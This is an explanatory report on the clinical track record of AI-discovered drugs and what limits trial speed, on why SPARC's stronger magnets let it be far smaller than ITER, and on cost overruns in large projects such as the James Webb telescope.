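Estimates of the usual success rates vary by source. Jayatunga and colleagues compared phase I with a historical average of 40 to 65 per cent. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) gives the FDA's general figure as about 70 per cent, and against that the phase I advantage could be luck. For phase II, BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites an industry average of 29 per cent from the data company PitchBook, which makes 40 per cent look like an improvement, but ten drugs are too few to tell.

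If the pattern is real, it arises because the two phases test different things. Phase I mostly tests whether the body absorbs the molecule, how long it lasts and whether it is toxic. Phase II tests whether acting on the molecule's target in the body helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI has become good at making molecules with suitable drug properties but does not yet reduce the risk that acting on the target won't help patients.

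*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises a less flattering explanation from Andreas Bender and colleagues. Most AI programmes work on well-understood targets and familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Some of the drugs were also old ones that AI had matched to a new disease, and they had already passed safety tests.

The sample has since grown. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled drugs in human trials, 60 of which had completed phase I.

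### The leading drugs, and one that failed

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the best test of whether AI can find new biology. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that kills half of patients within three to four years. Insilico's software picked out both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it. The company went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, puts the traditional time at three to four years.

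In the phase IIa trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by 98 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml in the 17 on placebo. The difference of 119 ml is encouraging, but combining the published margins of error gives a range of about −11 to 248 ml, which just includes zero. Seven patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three on placebo.

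Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is further along. Takeda bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics, which used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. In two phase III trials with 1,801 patients, about 70 per cent of those taking zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent of those on placebo. It also beat Sotyktu, an approved pill that acts on the same protein, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*.

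REC-994 is a clear failure. Recursion, an American company that screens drugs with automated microscopes and AI, tested it in people with a disease that causes leaky blood vessels in the brain. The drug was safe in a year-long trial of 62 people, and early scans suggested that it worked, but the apparent benefit faded when patients took it for longer. Recursion dropped it in 2025. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) also describes a drug from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get past an early trial.

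The FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug by mid-November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), a website that compiles company and registry announcements. Zasocitinib is closest to approval, with a decision due in the first quarter of 2027, but Nimbus's own head of research rejects calling it the "first AI-approved drug".

China has conditionally approved Mprosevir, a COVID-19 pill that its developers call AI-assisted. Chemists first screened 49 billion compounds by another method. An AI model then narrowed the remaining 100 or so to nine in a few days, and six of those worked well in the laboratory, according to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*. If new uses of old drugs count, AI also contributed to an earlier approval. BenevolentAI's software identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible COVID-19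 treatment in February 2020, and the FDA approved it for that use in 2022.

Zasocitinib and Mprosevir act on targets that other companies' drugs had already proved in patients. Rentosertib's target is new, and its phase III trial will take years.

### Where the time in a trial goes

In that trial, Insilico dosed the first patient in September 2026 and plans to enrol 320 people at 47 Chinese hospitals and treat each for 52 weeks. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results, 37 months after the start. Treating the last patient takes one year of that, and finding patients takes most of the other two, at a rate of about one per hospital every three and a half months. The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start if all goes well (Insilico Medicine (2026)).

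Finding patients twice as fast would cut the trial from 37 months to about 25. Even if all 320 signed up on the first day, it would still take a year.

AI can help recruit patients by reading medical records and flagging people who meet a trial's entry rules. Ozan Unlu and colleagues tested this in a randomised study at a Boston hospital group, published in JAMA in 2025. They split 4,476 possible candidates for a heart-failure trial into two groups, and staff screened one with the help of a language model and the other by hand. The trial enrolled 35 people from the AI group and 19 from the other. That is nearly twice as many, but the numbers are small, and almost everyone in both groups was ineligible, unreachable or unwilling to join.

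A trial can be smaller if it enrols only patients who will respond to the drug. If a drug helps only a quarter of patients, the average effect is a quarter of what it would be if everyone responded and, by the sample-size formula, the trial needs 16 times as many people. A test that identifies the responders avoids this increase, though the company then has to screen four people for each one it enrols. The standard example is the breast cancer drug Herceptin, which acts on a protein that only about a quarter of breast tumours overproduce. A trial of 469 women with such tumours was enough to show that it worked.

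AI could find such groups when no simple test exists. In 2025 Vaghari, Kourtzi and colleagues re-analysed a failed trial of the Alzheimer's drug lanabecestat. Their model used brain scans and other data from the start of the trial to predict how fast each patient would decline. Among patients predicted to decline slowly, the drug appeared to slow the loss of mental function by 46 per cent. But anyone who splits a failed trial in enough ways will find a group that did well by chance, so a new trial is needed to confirm the result.

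A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about, such as tumour size instead of survival. Rentosertib's trial uses lung capacity because waiting for enough deaths would take longer or need many more patients. Emerson Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that using surrogates instead of survival shortens cancer trials by about 11 months.

A surrogate can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, since patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers ran a large trial, 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. AI might find better surrogates in scans or blood samples, but researchers would still have to check them against what later happened to patients.

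**Smaller control groups.** A model trained on past patients can predict how each participant would fare without the drug, and statisticians can subtract that prediction from the actual result. If predictions and results have a correlation of ρ, the unexplained variance and the number of patients needed both fall to 1 − ρ² of their original values. In an Alzheimer's trial re-analysed by the drug company AbbVie and the start-up Unlearn, the correlation was 0.30 to 0.39, which would cut the number of patients needed by 9 to 15 per cent. A correlation of 0.7 would cut it by about half, but predicting a disease that well is hard.

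This method keeps a real control group. Replacing that group entirely with simulated patients would save more, but then nobody could tell a drug's effect from a flaw in the model.

Once the last patient finishes a trial, the remaining analysis and review are mostly paperwork and judgement, and AI might save months there. The FDA normally aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application, or six for priority cases like zasocitinib. In December 2025 it qualified its first AI tool for use in drug trials, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies. More consistent scoring reduces noise, so the tool could also make trials slightly smaller. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among senior staff has left the pace of the agency's own AI plans uncertain.

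Safety testing keeps some trials large regardless of AI, as with the hepatitis C drugs. About ten patients per group would have been enough to show that zasocitinib beats a placebo, but Takeda needed hundreds to compare it with an existing pill and to look for side effects. For drugs that people take for years, international guidelines call for giving the drug to about 1,500 people in total, at least 100 of them for a full year.

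### What the COVID-19 vaccines compressed

The fastest vaccine developed before 2020, for mumps, took about four years. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation in the United States.

| Event | Date in 2020 | Days since genome |
|---|---|---|
| China shares the genome | 11 January | 0 |
| Moderna and government scientists settle the vaccine's sequence | 13 January | 2 |
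| First volunteer injected | 16 March | 65 |
| Phase III starts | 27 July | 198 |
| Full phase III results, application to the FDA | 30 November | 324 |
| Emergency authorisation | 18 December | 342 |

Design took two days out of 342, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1 per cent of the time. Design was quick because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew which protein to copy and how to keep it in the right shape.

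Much of the time saved came from overlapping steps that companies usually take in order. Moderna began phase II before it had finished phase I. Pfizer and BioNTech, which made the first authorised vaccine, combined phases II and III in one trial. Manufacturers also produced doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies normally wait because most candidates fail, which would waste the money spent on the next step. The US government took over much of that risk, giving Moderna up to $955 million for development and ordering 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion. Money also paid for faster recruitment. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people in under three months, or some 350 a day.

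A high infection rate shortened the wait for results from Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine trial. A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have caught the disease, and Moderna's placebo group was catching COVID-19 at a rate of about 5.7 per cent a year. With 15,000 people on placebo, that gives about 70 cases a month, so the 185 cases in the final analysis would take under three months. At a tenth of the infection rate, they would take more than two years. A few years earlier, the Zika epidemic faded before developers could test whether their vaccines protected anyone.

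Some waiting periods were not shortened. The two doses of Moderna's Covid vaccine were given 28 days apart, and the FDA wanted a median of two months of safety follow-up after the second. A typical participant therefore had to be followed for about three months, and the whole phase III trial took 126 days from first injection to full results. The FDA reviewed the application in 18 days, compared with months for an ordinary drug.

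Later Covid vaccine trials could be much smaller. To extend the Pfizer vaccine to children aged 5 to 11, regulators mainly compared antibody levels in a few hundred children with those of young adults. They could use antibodies as a surrogate for protection because earlier trials had shown that people with similar levels were protected.

### RECOVERY

RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, was fast because it was simple. The Oxford researchers Peter Horby and Martin Landray enrolled the first patient nine days after drafting the protocol. Eighty-nine days later they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Among patients on the drug, 22.9 per cent died within 28 days, compared with 25.7 per cent of those on usual care. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3 per cent of those given the drug died, compared with 41.4 per cent of those on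 usual care.

Finding a difference of 2.8 percentage points takes about 3,700 patients per group. RECOVERY could enrol thousands of patients because 176 hospitals took part, doctors filled in short forms, and the researchers followed patients through existing health records. Two FDA officials later estimated that only about 5 per cent of the groups in COVID-19 treatment trials were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer. Most of the world's trial capacity went into studies that could not give one, and better coordination could have prevented this without AI.

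RECOVERY was also a platform trial, which tests several drugs against one shared control group and can add or drop drugs along the way. With n patients per group, testing four drugs takes 8n patients in separate trials but 5n in one platform trial. Platform trials are a type of adaptive design, which changes as results come in, for example by moving patients to a better dose or stopping early. AI might help researchers plan such trials, but *TrialDesignBench* (2026) finds that AI has made little progress in choosing statistical designs.

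Randomisation proved hard to replace. In the United States, tens of thousands of Covid-19 patients received blood plasma from people who had recovered, outside any randomised trial, and some of the data looked promising enough for an emergency authorisation. The RECOVERY trial then randomised more than 11,000 patients and found that 24 per cent died both with and without plasma. Doctors could not see this lack of benefit in the earlier data because there was no randomised control group.

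RECOVERY had advantages that a trial of a new drug lacks. Doctors had used dexamethasone for decades, so it needed no phase I trial, and the outcome, death within 28 days, was quick to measure and unambiguous.

### The right target or a faster trial

Researchers have run large trials of HIV vaccines since the 1990s, but no vaccine has worked well enough to be licensed. HIV mutates fast and hides the parts that antibodies would need to recognise, so better-run trials would only have shown sooner that the vaccines did not work. This is the main argument for using AI to choose targets.

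Based on DiMasi's averages for trials, clinical testing costs about $1.05 billion per approved drug, including failures. If 88 per cent of drugs passed phase I instead of 60, and success rates in later phases stayed the same, the cost would fall only to about $980 million, because most of the extra drugs would fail in later, more expensive trials. Doubling the phase II success rate from 35 to 70 per cent would cut the cost to about $770 million. So far, AI-discovered drugs seem to have an advantage only in phase I, and they have yet to show the phase II improvement that would save much more.

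Choosing better targets is possible to some extent. Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that drugs whose targets have support from human genetics are 2.6 times as likely as other drugs to get from phase I to approval. The reasoning is that if people born with a less active version of a protein rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein may prevent it.

But that kind of evidence also comes from people. To predict which targets will work, an AI needs examples of past successes and failures in patients, and each example requires a trial. Laboratory data are far more plentiful but, as Scannell warns, often misleading. On this view, faster trials and better targets help each other, since trials that finish sooner provide training data for the next model.

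Researchers who use genetic databases face a similar wait. UK Biobank enrolled 500,000 volunteers aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. Researchers can search its records in minutes, but they have to wait for the volunteers to grow old to learn which of them develop dementia.

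## Can a better magnet replace a bigger fusion machine?

Fusion engineers think they can shrink their largest experiments by changing one component, the magnet. ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is more than three times as wide as SPARC, a machine that the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building near Boston. Both aim to produce about ten times as much fusion power as the heating power they receive. SPARC can be smaller because its magnetic field is more than twice as strong.

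### How a tokamak works

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The easiest reaction turns deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into a helium nucleus and a neutron. The nuclei repel each other and fuse only when they collide very fast, so the fuel has to be extremely hot. In ITER it will exceed 150 million kelvin, according to the Congressional Research Service's report *ITER* (2025). Fuel at that temperature is a plasma, and no solid container could hold it.

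A tokamak holds the plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber. Coils that loop through the hole of the doughnut produce the main magnetic field, and an electric current in the plasma twists the field, which keeps particles from drifting to the wall. The particles spiral along the field lines, so their heat escapes slowly.

Fusion gain, or Q, is the fusion power divided by the heating power put into the plasma. ITER's target is 500 megawatts of fusion from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10. The helium produced by fusion carries about a fifth of the energy and stays in the plasma, heating it, while the neutrons escape. At a Q of 10, the helium supplies 100 megawatts, twice as much as the heaters. No tokamak has reached a Q of 1. JET, a European machine in England, came closest in 1997 with 0.67. Only the National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses its fuel with lasers, has passed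 1.

Q depends on how the heat from the helium compares with the heat that leaks out. Fusion needs two nuclei to meet, so its rate rises as the square of the plasma's density. Between about 100 and 200 million degrees, it also rises roughly as the square of the temperature. Pressure is proportional to density times temperature, so helium heating grows as the square of the pressure. The leak is proportional to the pressure divided by the confinement time, a measure of how long the plasma keeps its heat. The ratio of heating to leak is therefore proportional to

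pressure × confinement time

A bigger plasma has a longer confinement time because the heat has farther to travel. A stronger magnetic field can hold plasma at a higher pressure, and it insulates better because the particles spiral in tighter circles.

### The fourth power of the field

A magnetic field pushes back on the plasma with a pressure proportional to B², the square of its strength. Beta (β) is the plasma's pressure as a share of this magnetic pressure. Instabilities keep it to a few per cent in most tokamaks. The plasma's pressure is thus proportional to βB², and because fusion power per cubic metre grows as the square of the pressure,

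fusion power ∝ β² × B⁴ × V

where V is the volume of the plasma. Doubling the field at the same β multiplies the power by 16. A designer who wanted the same increase from size alone would need 16 times the volume, or a machine 2.5 times as wide. In a collider, by contrast, doubling the field only halves the ring.

The table compares the two designs. Most of the SPARC figures come from Creely, Greenwald and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of the SPARC tokamak*.

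| | ITER | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the plasma ring | 6.2 m | 1.85 m |
| Field at the centre of the plasma | 5.3 T | 12.2 T |
| Plasma volume | 840 m³ | about 20 m³ |
| Fusion power | 500 MW | about 140 MW |
| Fusion power per cubic metre | 0.6 MW | about 7 MW |
| Gain (Q) | 10 | about 11 |
| Pulse length | 400 s | 10 s |

SPARC's magnetic field is 2.3 times as strong as ITER's, but ITER's plasma has 42 times the volume. If fusion power depended only on volume and the fourth power of the field, SPARC's field would give it a factor of 28, and ITER would produce 42/28, or 1.5 times, as much power as SPARC. In the designs, ITER produces 3.6 times as much. Applied to ITER's design output, the same formula gives SPARC about 330 megawatts, more than twice its design figure.

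The missing factor is β, the ratio of the plasma's pressure to the magnetic pressure. At SPARC's planned density and temperature, the plasma's average pressure is about 6.6 atmospheres. The magnetic pressure of a 12.2-tesla field is about 580 atmospheres, so β is 1.1 per cent, compared with about 2.5 per cent in ITER's design. Including β cuts the formula's prediction for SPARC to about 70 megawatts, which is now too low by half. One reason is that the formula uses the average pressure. Fusion power depends on the square of the pressure at each point, so a plasma whose pressure peaks sharply in the middle produces more power than its average pressure implies. The formula indicates the direction and rough size of the gain, and designers use detailed simulations for more precise predictions.

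SPARC's designers chose a low β to leave a margin against instabilities. The machine would be far too small without its strong field, since a plasma of its size would produce only about 12 megawatts of fusion power at ITER's field and β.

### Where the stronger field came from

A tokamak's field is strongest at the inner edge of its coils and weaker in the plasma. ITER's main coils have to reach 11.8 tesla to produce 5.3 tesla in the plasma, according to *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*, by ITER's director-general (Barabaschi, 2025). The coils use niobium-tin, a superconductor that can carry much less current as the field rises further. This left the field nearly fixed, so ITER's designers could reach a Q of 10 only by making the plasma large.

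Physicists knew the advantages of strong magnetic fields long before they had a better superconductor. From the 1970s, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a series of compact tokamaks called Alcator, which used copper coils to produce strong fields. The last of them, Alcator C-Mod, set a record for plasma pressure in September 2016. *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026) traces the approach of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) back to that machine. But copper coils heat up within seconds and use enormous amounts of electricity, so they suit short experiments better than power plants.

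In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory near Zurich, found a ceramic that became superconducting, losing its electrical resistance, at a higher temperature than any other known material. Other groups soon found related ceramics that worked at even higher temperatures, including the rare-earth barium copper oxide now used in fusion magnets. Their most useful property for fusion is that they can carry large currents, when kept very cold, in magnetic fields too strong for niobium-tin.

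A ceramic is brittle, and current crosses poorly between its crystal grains unless they line up. Manufacturers therefore learned to grow the ceramic as a film a few thousandths of a millimetre thick on a metal strip, with layers in between that align the grains. Companies began selling long lengths of this tape in the late 2000s, about two decades after the discovery.

In September 2021, CFS and MIT tested a model coil that contained about 270 km of superconducting tape and reached 20 tesla. A helium system cooled the coil at 20 kelvin, compared with about 4 kelvin for ITER's magnets (*The SPARC Toroidal Field Model Coil Program*, 2023). The coil had no insulation between its turns, so current could pass through the surrounding metal around any spot that stopped superconducting. Shankland (2026) says in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that the result brought in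 $1.8 billion of investment.

Even for niobium-tin, the older superconductor, manufacturers had to expand production greatly to supply ITER. The world made about 15 tonnes of the strand a year, and ITER needed almost 700 tonnes, which would have taken 47 years at that rate. Nine suppliers raised output to a peak of 100 tonnes a year and finished in about eight years. Making all the superconducting magnets, including the conductor, took about 17 years.

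### ITER's cost and delays

The project dates from 1985, and the agreement among its seven members (the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) took effect in 2007. Since then its managers have replaced the schedule twice. The table is based on Congressional Research Service data, with costs adjusted for inflation.

| Plan | First experiments | Deuterium–tritium operation | Total cost |
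|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2020 | | $10 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | $15.2 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | $20.4 billion |

The 2024 revision delayed ITER's first experiments by nine years, but it delayed milestones that are comparable across the two plans by only three to four years, according to ITER (2024). The first experiments aren't comparable because the one planned for 2025 was a brief hydrogen test at 1/150 of the full plasma current, with parts of the machine still missing. Under the 2024 plan, a more complete reactor will start with 27 months of research. The machine should reach a Q of 10 in 2044, 59 years after the project began.

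Nobody can give ITER's cost precisely, because members contribute most of it as finished components instead of money. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States had paid $2.9 billion by 2023, about 9 per cent of the total, which implies a total cost of about $32 billion. ENR's *ITER Magnet Milestone Tests Fusion’s Construction Supply Chain* gives the European Commission's figure of about €22 billion and outside estimates as high as $65 billion, which ITER disputes. A cautious estimate is that the cost has roughly doubled.

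ITER blames poor quality control, overly optimistic plans, components that were harder to make than expected, and the pandemic, which closed factories and delayed shipping. The worst quality problems were in the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will surround the plasma, and the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the magnets. The edges of several vessel sections did not fit well enough to weld, so workers had to add metal to them and machine them back into shape. The shield's cooling pipes leaked because corrosion had cracked them, and the project replaced them.

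Alain Becoulet, a senior ITER scientist, also cites late deliveries and trouble with the regulator. Michel Claessens, a former ITER official, blames the way members divided the work. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, he told The Economist that each member wanted to make critical parts, and so the magnets came from six members. South Korea made four of the nine sections of the vacuum vessel and Europe made five. Dividing the work this way gave every member some of the industrial experience, which was one reason for joining, but it also created more places where parts might not fit.

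Most of these are execution costs, and a better-run project could have avoided many of them. An exception is the switch from beryllium to tungsten in the wall that faces the plasma, which accounts for about $1 billion of the latest $5.2 billion increase. Plasma erodes beryllium easily, and beryllium dust is toxic. Tungsten lasts longer and is the usual choice for future reactor designs. But ITER's plasma can tolerate only about a thousandth as much tungsten as beryllium, so the project has also had to add heating power and a system for coating the wall with boron.

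The 2024 plan was still in force in late 2026, and assembly was ahead of schedule. Installing a section of the vessel with its magnets took 18 months in 2021 and about seven in 2025. Workers lowered the sixth of nine such modules into place in July 2026, almost half a year early, according to 24tv.ua, a Ukrainian news site that cites ITER's newsletter. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that the last section has arrived. The final module should go in by mid-2027. In June 2026 the project's council welcomed a French decision to exempt the vacuum vessel from pressure-equipment rules, which ITER (2026) expects to save time and money.

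### SPARC in late 2026

CFS has raised about $4 billion, including $1 billion announced in July 2026. Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* quotes CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, as saying that SPARC was about 80 per cent complete and that he had no new completion date to give. In October the US government awarded the company another $85 million to develop chips and power electronics, in return for a stake.

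The $4 billion is about a fifth of the lowest estimate above for ITER, but it has to pay for a magnet factory and work on ARC, the power plant that CFS plans to build in Virginia in the 2030s, as well as for SPARC. SPARC would also do less than ITER. Its ten-second pulse is long enough to measure the gain, but ITER's 400-second pulses will let the plasma and the surrounding structure settle to steady temperatures. ITER will also test ways to make tritium inside the reactor.

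SPARC has slipped as well. *Core performance predictions in projected SPARC first-campaign plasmas with nonlinear CGYRO* (2024) expected construction to finish in 2025 and the first plasma in 2026. CFS now expects to switch the machine on in 2027, according to UA.News' *CFS to receive $85 million for fusion energy chips*. A company executive put completion at roughly 70 per cent in January 2026, and progress averaged about one and a half percentage points a month from then until the end of July. At that rate assembly would end in the autumn of 2027, although the last stages of building a complicated machine are often the slowest.

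The predicted gain, or Q, of about 11 assumes that SPARC will hold its heat as well as expected from a curve fitted to measurements on earlier tokamaks. If confinement is only 70 per cent as good, Creely and colleagues still expect a Q above 2. A 30 per cent shortfall lowers Q so much because a cooler plasma produces less fusion, and therefore less helium to heat it. CFS plans to pass a Q of 1 before trying for higher values.

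### What critics worry about

The heat that escapes from a tokamak flows through a thin layer at the edge of the plasma and lands on narrow strips of the divertor. The layer gets thinner as the field gets stronger, and it hardly widens in a larger machine. Engineers therefore compare designs by P × B / R, where P is the power that crosses the plasma's edge, B is the field strength and R is the radius of the ring. *The separatrix operational space of next-step fusion experiments* (2024) puts P at about 20 megawatts for SPARC, and ITER's is about 100. The ratio is 132 for SPARC and 85 for ITER, so by this measure SPARC's heat problem is about one and a half times as severe. ITER's divertor already has to withstand 10 to 20 megawatts per square metre, which Barabaschi calls unprecedented in conventional engineering.

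Short pulses help SPARC because its divertor has less time to heat up. The greater danger is sudden bursts of heat, which are common when a plasma runs in the high-confinement mode that SPARC needs for its best gain. The same 2024 study uses data from ASDEX Upgrade, a German tokamak, to argue that SPARC can run over a broad range of conditions in which heat escapes in many small releases instead of large bursts. SPARC could also suppress the bursts with correction coils. Another remedy is to reverse the D shape of the plasma's cross-section, which has prevented the bursts in three existing tokamaks. *Feasibility of Negative Triangularity Equilibria in the SPARC Tokamak* (2026) examines whether SPARC's tight chamber has room for this shape. None of these remedies has been tested at SPARC's field and power.

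**Forces in the magnets.** Magnetic pressure grows as B², so the 20-tesla model coil had to withstand about 2.9 times the pressure on ITER's main coils. Making a machine smaller does not reduce this pressure. It does reduce the amount of steel needed, because the minimum mass of structure that can hold a magnetic field is proportional to the energy stored in the field:

minimum mass = density of the steel × stored energy / stress the steel can bear

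ITER's main coils store 41 gigajoules. At a working stress of 600 megapascals, they need at least 540 tonnes of steel, whatever their shape. That is the physical minimum, and the real coils weigh more than ten times as much. Stored energy scales with volume and the square of the field strength, so SPARC's field stores about an eighth as much energy and its minimum steel mass is also about an eighth of ITER's.

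CFS has responded to concerns about forces with test results. By August 2026 it had tested 13 of SPARC's main magnets and found almost no difference between them. But a coil tested alone is not subject to all the forces it would face in a working tokamak, where neighbouring coils pull on it and the plasma current pushes it sideways. ITER has a similar problem and plans to test several of its main coils at only half their operating current, because a single coil would deform at full current without extra support. *Impact of mechanical constraints on tokamak design* (2026) examines these mechanical limits for future power plants with strong fields.

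At full power, SPARC's wall would receive about three times as many neutrons per square metre as ITER's. SPARC will run for too little time to do much damage, so it can't show how well materials would last in a power plant that runs all year. Neutrons gradually spoil the superconducting tape, and the thickness of shielding needed to stop them depends on the shield's material, not the machine's size. A compact reactor therefore has to give a larger share of its space to shielding, which limits how far a stronger magnet can shrink it. An MIT design for ARC published in 2015 proposed a vacuum vessel that operators would regularly replace. In June, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC, but a plant would have to run for years to show how long its materials last.

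Nobody has run a plasma at SPARC's combination of density, field and gain, which *Conceptual Study of a Collective Thomson Scattering Diagnostic for SPARC* (2024) calls an "experimentally unexplored plasma regime". Phil Snyder, CFS's head of plasma physics, replies that a machine built for a Q above 10 has plenty of room to reach 1. According to Shankland, CFS could reach a Q of 1 either with the full field and an ordinary plasma or with a weaker field and the high-confinement mode. Snyder's argument is a good one for a Q of 1, but the maximum gain of 8 to 11 simulated in *Core performance predictions* requires the edge of the plasma to behave as predicted and operators to control the bursts well enough to protect the machine.

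### AI in the control room

In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported in Nature that a neural network had controlled a real tokamak. Engineers usually design separate controllers for a plasma's position, current and shape. The team instead trained one network by trial and error in a simulator, then used it on the Swiss machine, TCV, without further training. The network used 92 measurements to set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes, including a reversed D, and briefly kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at once. A follow-up from the same collaboration cut shape errors by up to 65 per cent and made training at least three times as fast.

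Two years later, Jaemin Seo and colleagues used a similar method to avoid tearing, an instability that breaks up the magnetic field and can end a pulse. On the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, their model forecast tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead. A controller then adjusted the heating beams and the plasma's shape so that the pressure stayed high without setting off the instability.

This kind of control could also shrink reactors, because fusion power rises with the square of β. If better control let a machine run safely at a 20 per cent higher β, it would produce 44 per cent more power with the same magnets and volume. The tests so far were short and used research tokamaks that produce almost no fusion power. In 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to help CFS plan SPARC's pulses with a fast simulator, but the plans can't be checked until the machine runs.

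The stronger field came from new superconducting materials, not from AI. The Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026) reports that Joe Paluska, CFS's head of marketing, credits computing and AI for some of the recent progress in fusion but considers advances in materials the most crucial. Bednorz and Müller found the first of the new superconductors by testing a class of ceramics that few others thought promising. Physicists still do not agree on why these materials superconduct, so better reasoning from the theories of 1986 would probably not have led to them. AI might have shortened the two decades manufacturers then spent learning to make good tape, but they would still have had to make and test each batch.

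ITER's members chose their design when nobody could buy enough high-temperature superconducting tape for a reactor. With niobium-tin magnets, a plasma about 6 metres in radius was probably close to the smallest that could reach a Q of 10, so a cleverer design would not have made ITER nearly as small as SPARC. This minimum size remained for decades after physicists knew that a stronger field would reduce it.

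## How much of the cost of large scientific projects is overrun?

The estimated cost of ITER has roughly doubled, partly because of corroded pipes and steel sections that didn't fit. An overrun is the amount by which a project's cost exceeds an earlier estimate. It overlaps with execution cost, but a project can overrun without wasting anything if the estimate was too low, and it can waste money and still finish on budget if the estimate already allowed for rework and delay.

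The size of an overrun depends on which estimate the analyst starts from, whether both figures use the same year's prices, and whether the project's scope stayed the same. Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter (2003), in *Megaprojects and Risk*, start from the estimate at the time of the decision to build, which they call the internationally accepted standard. The managers of two large Danish crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links, wanted to start from a later budget, drawn up after politicians had changed the designs and the project companies had taken charge. The later budget would show how well the managers did their job, while the earlier estimate shows how wrong the figure was when politicians approved the project. The choice can matter a lot, since *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) found larger overruns between the decision to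 build and the start of construction than during construction itself.

### Flyvbjerg's data

Bent Flyvbjerg has collected the best-known figures on large projects. His *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) covers 258 transport projects in 20 countries, and nine out of ten went over budget. The average overrun, measured in constant prices from the decision to build, was 44.7 per cent for railways, about 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and about 20 per cent for roads. Estimates did not improve over the 70 years the data cover. Flyvbjerg takes this as a sign that honest error can't be the main cause, because forecasters would have learned from it. He thinks promoters understate costs to win approval.

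Bent Flyvbjerg's later samples are larger. He and Dirk Bester gathered data on 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, according to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure Projects History of Understated Costs and Overstated Benefits* (2021). His 2023 book with Dan Gardner drew on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. Only 8.5 per cent met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits, he told Thought Economics in *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget expectations*. Average overruns ranged from about 1 per cent for solar farms to 238 per cent for nuclear waste stores, according to Lewis Lin's *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns*.

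A few extreme overruns account for much of these averages. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 18 per cent of IT projects exceeded their budgets by more than half, and that the average overrun among these was 447 per cent. Even if all the others had finished on budget, the average overrun across all the IT projects would be about 80 per cent.

Flyvbjerg's transport study included every project for which he could get data, so its sample was not random. Other reviews have found quite different overruns. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) cites one with an average of just over 50 per cent and another, of about 3,500 projects, with typical overruns of 40 to 200 per cent. Results for railways also may not apply to telescopes.

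An overrun is a percentage of the original estimate. To express it as a share of the final cost, divide it by one plus itself:

share of final cost = overrun / (1 + overrun)

The railway average of 44.7 per cent is therefore 0.447/1.447, or 31 per cent of what the railways finally cost.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope is an infrared observatory with a 6.5-metre mirror and a sunshield the size of a tennis court, both of which had to unfold in space. NASA launched it in December 2021. The table shows how its estimated cost grew. The last column gives the overrun measured from each estimate to $9.66 billion, the estimate at launch.

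| Estimate | Total cost | Planned launch | Overrun from this estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First idea, 1990s | $0.5 billion | | 1,830% |
| Main contract, 2002 | $2 billion | | 380% |
| Formal baseline, 2009 | $4.96 billion | June 2014 | 95% |
| Independent panel, 2010 | $6.5 billion | September 2015 | 49% |
| New baseline, 2011 | $8.84 billion | October 2018 | 9% |
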